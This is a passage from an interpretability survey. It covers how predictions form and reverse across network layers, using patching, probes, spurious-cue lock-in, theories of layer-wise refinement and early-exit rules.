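The jump probably makes the change look more sudden than it is, because a small movement can change which centroid is nearest. The states keep clustering around their centroids for about ten more layers. For sports, the jump was only 7 to 19 points, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages.

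The centroids work across types of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from one type, such as citizenship, identified 91% of the answers to other types, compared with 94% for ordinary centroids. Removing the output layer's directions for the answer words from every state left the figure at 94%, so the centroids don't reflect only those directions. Rana points out that a model could still be preparing to output the word in some other form, which these tests would not detect.

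To find out whether later layers use the centroids, Rana took 121 to 233 wrong answers per model and shifted the state at one layer:

h′ = h + c(right answer) − c(given answer).

If the state is (2, 5), the right answer's centroid is (3, 2), and the given answer's centroid is (1, 4), then the new state is (4, 3). The shift preserves whatever distinguishes this question from others with the same answer.

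These shifts corrected almost no errors before the onset. After it, they corrected more errors the later they were applied, and late in the network they corrected most of them. Random shifts of the same length changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases, but rarely to the right answer. Shifts toward a third, randomly chosen answer produced that answer 82% to 95% of the time, so the high correction rates don't mean that the models had the right answer stored somewhere.

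The latest shifts are also the weakest evidence that the network normally uses the centroids. At 90% of depth, a shift is 42% to 49% as long as the state, and few layers remain, so it may change the output directly. Smaller shifts near the onset are more informative. At the last tested depth before the onset, full shifts of 5% to 8% of the state's length corrected at most 1% of errors. At the first tested depth at or after the onset, half-shifts of about the same size corrected 4% to 16%. In Llama-3.2-1B, a shift of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of errors at the onset layer and at most 2% before it. Even a 44% shift corrected no more than 4% before the onset, the same as a random shift.

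Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last position only at the onset and overrides anything added there earlier. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that a state from a sentiment question had no lasting effect on a multiple-choice question when swapped in early. Rana has not tested this explanation. One test would be to shift the state early and then block the attention steps that bring in the answer.

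### Near misses

Rana also asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, with the four options in four different orders. A wrong answer to the open question counts as a *near miss* if the model picks the right option in at least three of the four orders, and otherwise as a *gap*. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of the wrong answers in the three larger models, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B, close to the rate of about 5% that independent random guesses would produce.

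At the onset layer, Rana ranked the centroids by their distance from the state and recorded the rank of the right answer's centroid. The median rank was 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 for gaps. This rank separated near misses from gaps with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. It did so even in Llama-3.2-1B, so that model's few near misses cannot all have been lucky guesses. The right answer's rank in the final output did about as well (0.77 to 0.82). The model's confidence in its reply did worse (0.49 to 0.66), but it is the only one of the three measures that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

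A median rank of 1 means that in at least half of a model's near misses, the hidden state at the onset layer was closest to the right answer's centroid, but the model then answered wrongly. By this measure, those near misses are late reversals. Some may instead be errors in the measure, because the nearest centroid at that layer differed from the model's own answer on 17% to 33% of all questions.

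### Readable before usable

Rana's readout and shifts start to work at about the same depth. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that two similar tests start to work many layers apart. They gave 16 language models short Python programs whose result is a single digit, and ended each prompt just before that digit. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers.

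They tested the same last-position state in two ways. First, they used a linear probe to read the right digit from the state. If this succeeds, the answer is *available*. Second, they inserted the state, at the same layer, into a prompt that contains the closing question but not the program. The remaining layers have no access to the code, so a right answer has to come from the inserted state. The prompt favours some digits by itself, so they subtracted the logits it gives without any insertion. The answer is *ready* at the first layer where both tests succeed.

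On average, the answer was available 10.7 layers before it was ready, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42%. Chen, Guo and colleagues call this interval "brewing".

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It can never be negative, because readiness also requires the probe to be correct. Without that requirement, the probe still succeeded first, or at the same layer, for 74.2% of programs. The probe's first correct reading can also be due to chance. The average gap stayed at around ten layers when the probe had to be correct at two or three layers in a row, although probes on neighbouring layers can be correct by the same chance.

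The model also cannot reliably use a "ready" state. In a separate test, the researchers inserted states into an almost identical prompt, allowed any token as the answer and subtracted nothing. The first ready state produced the right digit in only 20% to 44% of cases, depending on the type of program, compared with 3% to 18% for states from earlier layers.

The second test also misses some answers that the model gets right. Among programs that never became ready, 17.7% ended with the right digit, and at the last layer the test recovered only 28.4% of the right answers that should have been easiest to recover. Only the output layer comes after the last layer, so the inserted state gives the model's own logits. The subtraction, or the way the test pools all other tokens into one class, must therefore have changed the answer. With the bare prompt, the most likely digit, 1, is about 15 times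 as likely as the least likely digit, so the subtraction can lower the score for 1 by about 2.7 logits relative to another digit.

### Right answers that form and are then lost

Chen, Guo and colleagues sort the programs into four outcomes. The table shows the share with each outcome for three of their six program types in the main model. It leaves out the 0.1% to 5.9% of programs for which the probe never found the answer.

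| Outcome | Ready at some layer? | End of the path | Tracking a value | Arithmetic | Nested functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | yes | right | 70.8% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| Overprocessed | yes | wrong | 13.8% | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Misresolved | no | one wrong digit dominates the late layers | 5.4% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Unresolved | no | no digit dominates the late layers | 9.9% | 26.7% | 39.6% |

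Overprocessed programs are late reversals. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, their share grew from 25.4% to 47.5%, while the share of resolved programs fell from 42.6% to 12.6%. The share of programs whose answer was ever ready fell only from 68% to 60%, so most of the drop in resolved programs came from reversals after the answer was ready.

Chen, Guo and colleagues say the main failure on nested functions occurs before readiness. The share of programs whose answer was ever ready fell from about 79% with one level of nesting to 40% with three. But losses after readiness grew sharply here too, from 23% of ready answers at one level to about 94% at three, where only 2.5% of programs were resolved.

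Luck may account for many of these apparent losses. With three levels of nesting, only about 5% of the final outputs were right, fewer than random guessing would get, so it seems unlikely that the model had worked out 40% of the answers at some point. As with the internal classifiers of image networks, a program counts as solved if the readings are right at any layer, and 28 layers give many chances for a lucky match. A good baseline would be how often both tests agree, at some layer, on a randomly chosen wrong digit.

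Of 112 overprocessed programs examined more closely, 28 had final outputs that were not digits. For 82 of the other 84, the logit lens could locate the layer where the wrong digit took the lead for good. In 65 of those 82, this happened in the last six layers.

The researchers then tried to restore the lost answers. Two layers after the answer first became ready, they replaced the state with a blend of 30% of the earlier state and 70% of the current one. This repaired 47.8% of the overprocessed cases they sampled, averaged over the six types of program. Adding the earlier state six layers later repaired about 26%.

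The same blend also broke right answers. Resolved programs kept their right answer in only 77% of cases on average, and in 60% for arithmetic. Applied to all arithmetic programs that had been ready, the blend would correct about 14% of all programs and break about 10%. Using it also requires knowing the right answer, because otherwise one cannot tell when the state became ready. The repairs show that the earlier state can still push the output toward the right digit, but the study did not test whether an earlier state that decodes to a wrong digit would push the output toward that digit just as often.

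Patching can also test one part of a layer. Chen, Guo and colleagues compared programs written as loops with versions that spell out each repetition. The main model did better on the loops. Copying the output of one late feed-forward network from the loop run into the run on the matching spelled-out program closed 60% of the gap in the correct digit's logit. Copying it from an unrelated program closed 30%. Copying two such outputs from the loop run closed 83% of the gap but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers.

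### When a misleading background can no longer be removed

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, applied patching to image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear in front of water, so a network can learn to classify the background instead of the bird. For each image, Wang and Lu made a matching one without the cue. They ran both through the network and, at one layer at a time, replaced the states in the cue's region with those from the matching image:

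new state = (1 − M) × original state + M × state without the cue,

where M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. They then measured *withdrawability*, which has the same form as the recovery above:

W(ℓ) = (z − z(ℓ)) / (z − z₀).

Here z is the logit of the class predicted from the original image, z(ℓ) is its logit after the replacement at layer ℓ, and z₀ is its logit for the image without the cue. Suppose the logit for "water bird" is 5 with water in the background and 2 without it. If replacing the region at an early layer gives 2.6, withdrawability is 0.8, so the replacement removes most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a later layer gives 4.7, withdrawability is only 0.1.

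*Lock-in* begins at the first layer where withdrawability is at or below a chosen threshold and remains so for a set number of layers. Wang and Lu found lock-in in 86% to 93% of the images they analysed. The table includes results for UrbanCars, where the misleading cues are the background and an object near the car.

| Dataset and network | Median lock-in depth | Middle half of images | Best correction comes before lock-in | Advantage of correcting before lock-in |
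|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 61% | 54–69% | 88.2% | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 57% | 50–65% | 91.0% | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 66% | 57–75% | 83.4% | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 62% | 54–71% | 86.7% | 7.0 points |

The last column compares the best layer before lock-in with the best layer after it, using worst-group accuracy. This is the network's accuracy on the combination of class and cue where it does worst, such as water birds on land. The earlier layer should have an advantage, because lock-in is defined as the point after which replacing this region has little effect.

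By lock-in, the cue's information has spread to other parts of the state, and changing those parts might still remove its influence. In a vision transformer that classifies from the class token, withdrawability has to reach zero by the end, because the output layer ignores the image patches. But it usually collapses earlier than this requires, with about 40% of the network remaining.

Wang and Lu also trained a correction method that doesn't need the matching image at test time, but it does need the cue's location. One component chooses a layer for each image, and another fills in the cue's region from its surroundings. Averaged over the two networks, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.8% without correction, 91.4% with correction at the best fixed layer and 93.8% with a layer chosen for each image. On UrbanCars, the figures were 47.7%, 73.9% and 77.3%. Most of the gain on both datasets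 came from correcting at a fixed layer, and choosing the layer for each image added a smaller improvement.

### Choosing an option, then its letter

In multiple-choice questions, the answer also moves between token positions. Wong and colleagues trained probes to identify the winning option in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The probes succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in late layers at the end of the prompt, just before the answer letter.

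The researchers then reassigned the letters at random without retraining the probes. At the line break, the probes could still identify the option with the right content, but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, they could identify the new letter, but not the option's content. These results are the evidence for the two stages described in the first section.

Patching shows that the early choice doesn't directly control the letter. Wong and colleagues replaced only the part of the state that the probes read. Replacing it at the line break after the last option barely changed the right letter's logit, but replacing it at the final token of the prompt moved the logit to its value in the donor's run, and sometimes beyond.

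Earlier positions also affect the answer. After each option, one direction in the hidden state indicates whether that option is right. Copying the value along this direction between options with the same letter recovered 75% to 87% of the logit difference in the Llama model and 38% to 45% in Qwen3-8B. The models seem to use these separate signals for each option, even though the finished choice at the line break has little direct influence.

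### Instructions and subjects that no longer matter

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used patching to find the layer at which models start to follow an instruction. One of their prompts lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", then asks for the value of one field. They replaced the states at the word "glyph" in the request with those from a prompt that asks for "fruit". In the early layers of three Llama models, this often changed the answer from "sigma" to "orange". After a certain layer, which they call the onset, it almost never did. Patches at the last position had almost no effect before the onset and more afterwards.

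The onset varied between tasks and models, but adding a second step, such as returning the first letter of the value, did not systematically move it deeper. This suggests that the models process the instruction at a similar depth regardless of how many steps it requires.

The method fits two flat levels to the flip rates, so it always finds a break and can't show how abrupt the change is. The break also marks where the model stops depending on the instruction word at its original position, which may be later than where it starts using the word. A control that swapped words from the list instead had no effect at any layer. It could not have had one, because the list comes before the request and these models process text from left to right, so the states for the list are identical in both prompts.

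In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) makes the stronger claim that models commit to an answer early and that no later layer corrects it, even when it is wrong. In Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin replaced the hidden states at the subject of a factual prompt with those for a different subject. This changed 22.5% of predictions in layers 0 to 3, 17.6% in layers 8 to 11, and none of 596 in layers 12 to 15.

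By layer 12 of 16, replacing the hidden state at the subject's position no longer changes the answer. Jacopin concludes that the answer is irrevocable by then, but the result applies only to that position. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Rana still corrected 83% of wrong answers by shifting the hidden state at the last position, 90% of the way through the layers.

Jacopin's second task, completing rhymes with the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, also raises doubts about the claim. The full model produced 2 rhymes in 10 attempts, but 8 when Jacopin skipped the last two layers. The sample is small, but it suggests that those layers often override a rhyme that earlier layers prepared. Adding a contradictory signal in the last three layers did not change the chosen word, even at twice the original strength. This supports the claim, but Jacopin accepts that such stability could be a general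 property of networks with residual connections. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers often undo part of the previous layer's update, but an answer can survive such corrections, so their result doesn't settle the question.

### Borrowed states in an unfamiliar context

A patched state comes from a real run, but its combination with the rest of the network may never occur naturally. This mattered in the attempts to repair overprocessed programs, where replacing the later state completely with the earlier one repaired only 10.4% of them, while blending the two repaired 47.8%. Wong and colleagues saw the same problem in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When the options had moved, copying a whole state between options with the same letter recovered 18% of the logit difference, while copying a single direction recovered 75%. The whole state also carried the content of the wrong option.

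A failed patch therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) gives another possible reason in its title. If several separate layers can each supply a fact, replacing the state at one of them may not change the answer.

Results also differ between models of similar size. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) reworded mathematics problems without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "$5" with "5 dollars". For each model, they took 60 problems it had solved only in the original wording, then patched hidden states from the original run into the reworded run at the words that differed. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The errors may be more spread out in the last two models, as Han and colleagues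 conclude, or the patched states may fit the reworded problem less well.

### How the depths compare

The measurements in this section give depths from about 10% to 75%, partly because they detect different events.

| Study | Event | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Guo and colleagues | A probe first reads the right digit | 10–19% |
| Chen, Guo and colleagues | The answer is first ready | 42–52% |
| Rana | The model's answer becomes readable at the last position | 47–71% |
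| Wang and Lu | The cue's region loses control | 57–66% |
| Jacopin | The subject's position loses control | 75% |

The two ranges for code are averages for the six program types across all 16 models. They record the earliest layer with a success, which biases them toward layers nearer the input. Jacopin's figure is coarse because the patches covered four layers at a time.

Even the same event can occur at different depths in different models. Rana's four models differed widely, although they answered the same questions. *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026), a self-published report on three smaller models, finds that the effect of swapping hidden states changes sharply 62% to 71% of the way through the layers, while probe results on the same kind of model change gradually.

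In Llama-3.1-8B, factual answers become readable at the last position at layer 15. In the sycophancy experiments described earlier, patches showed that the letter of a multiple-choice answer had not reached that position before layer 17. This order is consistent with the model choosing the content first and then attaching the letter, although the two studies used different questions.

These depths also affect how to interpret a late reversal. Before the onset, Rana could change the last-position state considerably without steering the answer. If a lens or probe gives the right answer at such a layer and a wrong one later, the early reading may have had no influence on the output, so the later layers may not have overturned a decision. A reversal after the onset is stronger evidence of an overturned decision, because changing the state at those depths does redirect the answer.

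## Theories of why predictions settle early or change late

Patching can locate the depth at which an answer settles, but it doesn't explain why training produces networks that settle some answers early and change others late. Researchers have proposed four explanations: small steps that lower the loss, separation of the classes at a constant rate, early separation followed by compression, and a preference for easy cues. Most of the evidence concerns averages over many inputs, so applying any of these theories to a single prediction path requires an extra step.

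### Small steps that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, start from the fact that a residual block adds an update to the state. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the state increases. If the update is small, the loss changes by about the dot product of the update and the gradient. With a gradient of (0.4, −0.2) and an update of (−0.1, 0.1), for example, the loss changes by −0.04 − 0.02 = −0.06. Applying this to every block from i onwards gives

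final loss ≈ loss at h(i) + Σ F(h(j)) · g(j),

where g(j) is the gradient at state h(j). Training lowers the final loss, so it favours updates that point against the gradient. This is the *iterative refinement* theory, in which each block slightly improves the provisional answer.

In four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between update and gradient was negative at every block, most clearly in the later ones. At the last block of a 110-layer ResNet it was only about −0.1, where −1 would mean a step directly opposite the gradient. That is still well beyond chance, since two random directions in that 4,096-dimensional state typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. But only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, so the theory does not describe most of the movement.

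The approximation also fits early blocks poorly. In two of the networks, the first block changed the state by up to twice the state's length, which is too much for the approximation to hold, and dropping that block ruined accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks mostly build new features and later ones refine them. The later blocks do similar but not identical work. When most blocks in each stage of the 110-layer network shared weights but kept separate normalisation, test error was 6.6%, compared with 6.1% for the ordinary network.

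When late steps are small, predictions should change late mainly in close cases. If r blocks remain and each can change the lead by at most c, they cannot overturn a lead above r × c. For example, five blocks that each change the lead by at most 0.2 could overturn a lead of 0.6 but not one of 1.5.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on borderline images, whose answer would flip with a change of less than 10% in probability. The last five blocks often corrected these images, but the loss rose on images that were already right. When they ran the last block 20 extra times with its updates scaled down, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. On average, only 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, so the gain was about five images, and the loss on the whole test set rose.

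In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models that also use residual connections. The lenses' perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) fell from each layer to the next, as it does in transformers. Part of that fall is expected, because the lenses are trained to match the final output and later states are closer to it. *Is One Layer Enough?* cites self-repair as further support.

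### Separation at a constant rate

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how tightly the states of each class cluster compared with the distance between classes. Suppose the state is a single number, with two cats at 1 and 3 and two dogs at 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, so the variance within each class is 1. The means lie 3 from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between classes is 9. The ratio D is 1/9, or 0.11, and a smaller D means better separation. For longer states, the variances become matrices and

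D = Tr(S_within · S_between⁺),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that this matrix has. In trained networks, He and Su found that

D(ℓ) ≈ ρ^ℓ · D(0),

with the same factor ρ at every layer. For a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), ρ was 0.818, which halves D about every 3.5 layers. If D started at 100, it would be about 50 after 3.5 layers and 2.2 after 19. Across nine networks, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of D was between −0.997 and −1.000.

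The same improvement in D can raise accuracy by different amounts. If two equally common classes each follow a bell curve of the same width, the best cut-off between them classifies a share Φ(1/√D) of examples correctly, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

| D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 99.8% |

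D halves from each column to the next, but the gain in accuracy rises to 8 points and then shrinks to 2. A constant proportional decrease in D can therefore look like a fast middle phase followed by a plateau in accuracy.

He and Su's law does not easily account for a jump within one layer. With ρ = 0.818, the formula allows a gain of at most about 2.4 points per layer for two classes, and a similar calculation gives a limit of about 9 for 62 equally spaced classes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of readable answers rose by 39 points in one layer. This doesn't refute the law for image classifiers, which are what He and Su studied, and they report that it doesn't appear to hold for the language model BERT. In a transformer, attention can bring in an answer from another position in one step, which the law doesn't cover.

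The law has other limits. It describes training images late in training (from about the 100th pass through the data in one network), and it did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. In residual networks it holds from block to block instead of from layer to layer. The most important limit is that D is an average, so it can still fall at the expected rate when one cat image moves toward the dog images, if the other cat images cluster tightly enough.

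The mathematical support is limited. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves, under certain conditions, that a related ratio falls at least geometrically in networks whose layers are all linear. But He and Su point out that linear transformations leave their own measure, D, roughly unchanged. Both can be true because the ratio in the proof is the total spread within classes divided by the total spread between them. Shrinking a number unrelated to the class lowers that ratio without making the classes any easier to tell apart.

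Even in image networks, layers separate the classes at a constant rate only under some training settings. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, found that strongly nonlinear networks trained with little randomness separate the classes mostly in the late layers. Adding randomness through noisy labels, a higher learning rate, smaller batches or dropout (switching off random units) shifts the separation toward the early layers. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed about equally.

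They model this with a row of blocks joined by springs, with the last one pulled toward a target. The stretch of each spring stands for the separation that one layer achieves, and friction stands for nonlinearity. Without noise, each spring stretches further than the one before by

friction / stiffness.

If that ratio is 1 and four springs must cover a distance of 10, they stretch by 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without friction, each would stretch by 2.5. Noise shakes the blocks loose and evens out the stretches, and enough of it can put the longest stretches first. The analogy reproduces the measured patterns but doesn't derive them from a network's equations. If it holds, a higher learning rate alone could make one of two networks of the same design settle on its answers at a different depth from the other.

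### Separate first, compress later

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a large image classifier divides into two parts. The early layers, or *extractor*, make the classes separable by a linear probe. The remaining layers, or *tunnel*, compress the extractor's output and add little accuracy. The table shows the first layer where a linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, with its depth in brackets.

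| Network | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 7 (36%) | 7 (36%) | 8 (42%) |
| ResNet-34 | 20 (58%) | 17 (50%) | 29 (85%) |

Making a plain network deeper lengthened only the tunnel. Inside the tunnel, the number of independent directions with substantial variation fell to roughly the number of classes.

This can happen even in a network with a constant rate of separation. Once nearly every image is on the right side of the boundary, a probe's accuracy hardly changes as D falls further.

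Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and combined early layers from one stage of training with late layers (the tunnel) from the other. With first-stage early layers, accuracy on the first five classes was 92.0% with the first-stage tunnel and 92.5% with the second-stage tunnel. With second-stage early layers, it was about 51% with either tunnel. The tunnel therefore had much the same function for both tasks. Its training still mattered, since resetting its weights to their values before training badly damaged the network.

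Compression removes information that the training task didn't need. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes usually worked best just before the tunnel and got worse inside it. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pretrained transformers, where the best layer for a probe moves earlier as the new data differ more from the pretraining data.

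A test of whether a network loses right answers about its own classes has to use those classes. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, kept the classes and changed the images, for example by adding noise or altering the link between a digit and its colour. They trained linear classifiers on frozen layers with plenty of the altered images. In ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on noisy CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on noisy CIFAR-100. In vision transformers, the differences ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. The tunnel theory thus gives a reason to expect late reversals on unfamiliar inputs, at least in convolutional networks. However, these differences in average accuracy don't show how many images went from right to wrong.

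According to *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025), whether a tunnel forms depends partly on the *temperature* T, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Raising T from 1 to 10 cuts the highest probability for logits of 2, 1 and 0 from 0.67 to 0.37. A network trained at a high temperature therefore has to make its logits much larger to give confident answers. It does so along a few directions at first, and these come to dominate the states. Starting training with small logits has the same effect.

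An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed almost no tunnel. No layer before the last reached 99% of the final accuracy, and on unfamiliar data the last layer was only 5% worse, in relative terms, than the best layer. With small initial logits, a layer at 78% of depth reached that threshold, and the relative gap between the last and best layers on unfamiliar data rose to 22%. The 99% threshold is stricter than the 95% used for the table above, which explains some of the difference between the two studies, but the figures for unfamiliar data don't depend on it. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) uses the tunnel to simplify networks while they train.

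### Easy cues come first

A fourth theory is that early layers learn whatever simple cue predicts the label. Early answers would then be confidently wrong wherever that cue misleads.

Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one pass through the data and fitted a linear probe to each layer. Probes on early layers misclassified nearly all images in which the background contradicts the bird, but the share fell sharply at the last layer. The probes were more confident in these errors than in other errors, especially in early layers. Results were similar on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label.

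However, the probes learned from the same biased images. If the background is easy to read and usually matches the bird, a probe will rely on it whether or not the network does. The experiment shows that a probe can read the misleading cue from early layers, but not that later layers use it.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested more directly which features a network uses. They trained a ResNet-18 on images made of two small pictures, one above the other, either of which was enough to predict the label during training. They then blanked out the top picture and checked whether the network could classify the bottom one. They measured how easy each kind of picture is by averaging Baldock and colleagues' prediction depth over images.

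| Top picture (depth) | Bottom picture (depth) | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with top blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.8% |
| Photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.5% |

When the top picture was easier, the network learned almost nothing about the bottom one and performed at about chance. It hardly relied on the top picture when that was the harder of the two. The blank area probably did not cause the failures, because it did little harm in the other two rows. Murali and colleagues conclude that a misleading cue does harm only if it is easier for that network than the feature that defines the class. In a fifth case, with a white patch as the easy cue and digits below, accuracy averaged 69% but varied widely between training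 runs.

Easy cues are linked less strongly to early layers than to what a network learns. On CelebA, Uselis and Oh found that intermediate layers handled the shift about 20 points better than the last layer, even with classifiers trained only on the original data. Tiwari and colleagues found that the early layers did worst on the same dataset. One network had made a single pass through its data while the others had finished training, and the best intermediate layer may not be an early one. Still, a fully trained network evidently doesn't have its misleading cues in the early layers and its reliable features at the end.

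### Why nothing protects a right intermediate answer

Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the output,

(1/N) Σ −log p(right class of input i),

where p is the final probability and N is the number of training inputs. No intermediate prediction appears in this formula. An input that was right at layer 3 and ends with a probability of 0.3 for its class costs exactly as much as one that was wrong throughout and ends with the same probability.

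Even if the average loss fell steadily from layer to layer, the predictions for some inputs could still get worse. The example below has three dogs and a cat with folded ears. Each entry is the probability given to the correct class, so an answer is correct when its entry is above 0.5.

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Dog B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
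| Dog C | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average loss | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The average loss falls at every layer and accuracy stays at 75%, while dog C changes from wrong to right and the cat from right to wrong. This could happen if layers 2 and 3 treat drooping ears as evidence for a dog. Each layer applies the same weights to every input, and here the improvement on three dogs outweighs the harm to one cat. The worsening that Jastrzębski and colleagues saw on images already classified correctly is a milder trade-off of the same kind.

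The average loss isn't guaranteed to fall at every intermediate layer either. Training requires the sum of the dot products in the refinement formula to be negative, but one block can raise the loss if later blocks lower it enough to compensate. The loss is even less certain to fall on new inputs. In the 110-layer ResNet, the training loss fell evenly across the last blocks, while the test loss rose after the final one.

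Joint training, as in Kaya and colleagues' networks, also penalises wrong early answers, but each added loss is an average over inputs, so the answer for a single input can still change from right to wrong between layers. Preventing this would require a penalty that compares successive layers on the same input, and some training methods for early exits include one.

The missing guarantee explains why late reversals are possible, not how many to expect.

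### Where the theories differ

The table compares the theories with results from earlier sections. "Partly" means a theory fits the result but needs further assumptions to predict it.

| Observation | Small steps | Constant rate | Tunnel | Easy cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous inputs settle later | yes | partly | no | partly |
| States keep changing after the class has settled, as in TabPFN-3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
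| Skipping one late block of an image network changes few answers | yes | no | yes | no |
| Weakly held right answers turn wrong late | yes | no | partly | no |
| Early answers are confident and wrong | no | no | no | yes |
| Answers become readable within one layer | no | no | no | no |

Two results don't fit neatly into any column. In Kaya and colleagues' backdoored VGG-16, the white square changed most answers near the end of the network, far too many to be explained by small steps on close cases. The square also appeared to determine the answer only late in the network, even though it is about as easy a cue as an image can contain. The internal classifiers' training may explain this delay.

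The late reversals that false demonstrations cause in GPT-J may still be a form of refinement, even though the late layers move away from the truth. Refinement lowers the loss the model was trained to minimize, and in ordinary text, continuing an earlier pattern is usually a good prediction. Copying a false label may be the same loss-reducing step applied to a prompt where it gives the wrong answer.

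Researchers could distinguish these theories more easily by training one network design in several ways and recording its prediction at each layer. If the spring model is right, a higher learning rate should make answers settle earlier. If the tunnel matters, a higher softmax temperature should also make them settle earlier, but with more late reversals on altered images. If easy cues cause the confident early errors, breaking the link between background and label in the training data should remove those errors, even if no other setting changes.

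## Stopping at an early layer in practice

Early exit, which returns a classifier's answer from an intermediate layer, is a practical test of early commitment. Stopping once the answer has settled should not reduce accuracy, and stopping before later layers reverse a correct answer should improve it. But an exit rule can only estimate where the commitment layer is, because the later layers have not yet run.

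### Three rules for stopping

The common rules read the layers in order and return the last layer's answer if nothing triggers an earlier stop.

1. Confidence: find the highest class probability at each layer. Stop if it is at least λ.
2. Entropy: compute −Σ p log p over the class probabilities p at each layer. Stop if the result is below a chosen limit.
3. Patience: start a counter at zero. Add one when a layer's prediction matches the previous layer's, and reset the counter when it doesn't. Stop when the counter reaches t.

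Entropy depends on the probability of every class. The probabilities 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 give the same confidence, 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, so an entropy limit of 0.8 would stop the network only in the first case.

With t = 1, the patience rule stops at the second of two agreeing layers. It stops at layer 3 for image 1 and at layer 2 for the other three cat images, an average of 2.25 layers out of 6. It gets images 1 and 2 right, while the full network gets images 1 and 3 right, because the later layers reverse a correct answer for image 2 and correct a wrong one for image 3.

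Showing that the answers had settled therefore requires comparing the early and final answers for each input, since equal accuracy isn't enough. Even a perfect match shows only that the answer was readable at the exit, not that the network was using it.

### From BranchyNet to language models

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017; first presented in 2016) applied the entropy rule to three image networks, adding one or two side branches to each and training all the exits together.

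| Network | Stopped at first branch | Accuracy, original | Accuracy with exits | Speedup on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | 94.3% | 99.20% | 99.25% | 4.7× |
| AlexNet (CIFAR-10) | 65.6% | 78.38% | 79.19% | 2.4× |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 41.5% | 80.70% | 79.17% | 1.9× |

AlexNet's small gain could come from the way the branches changed training, rather than from stopping before later layers reversed a correct answer. Teerapittayanon and colleagues found that giving early branches more weight made the later ones more accurate.

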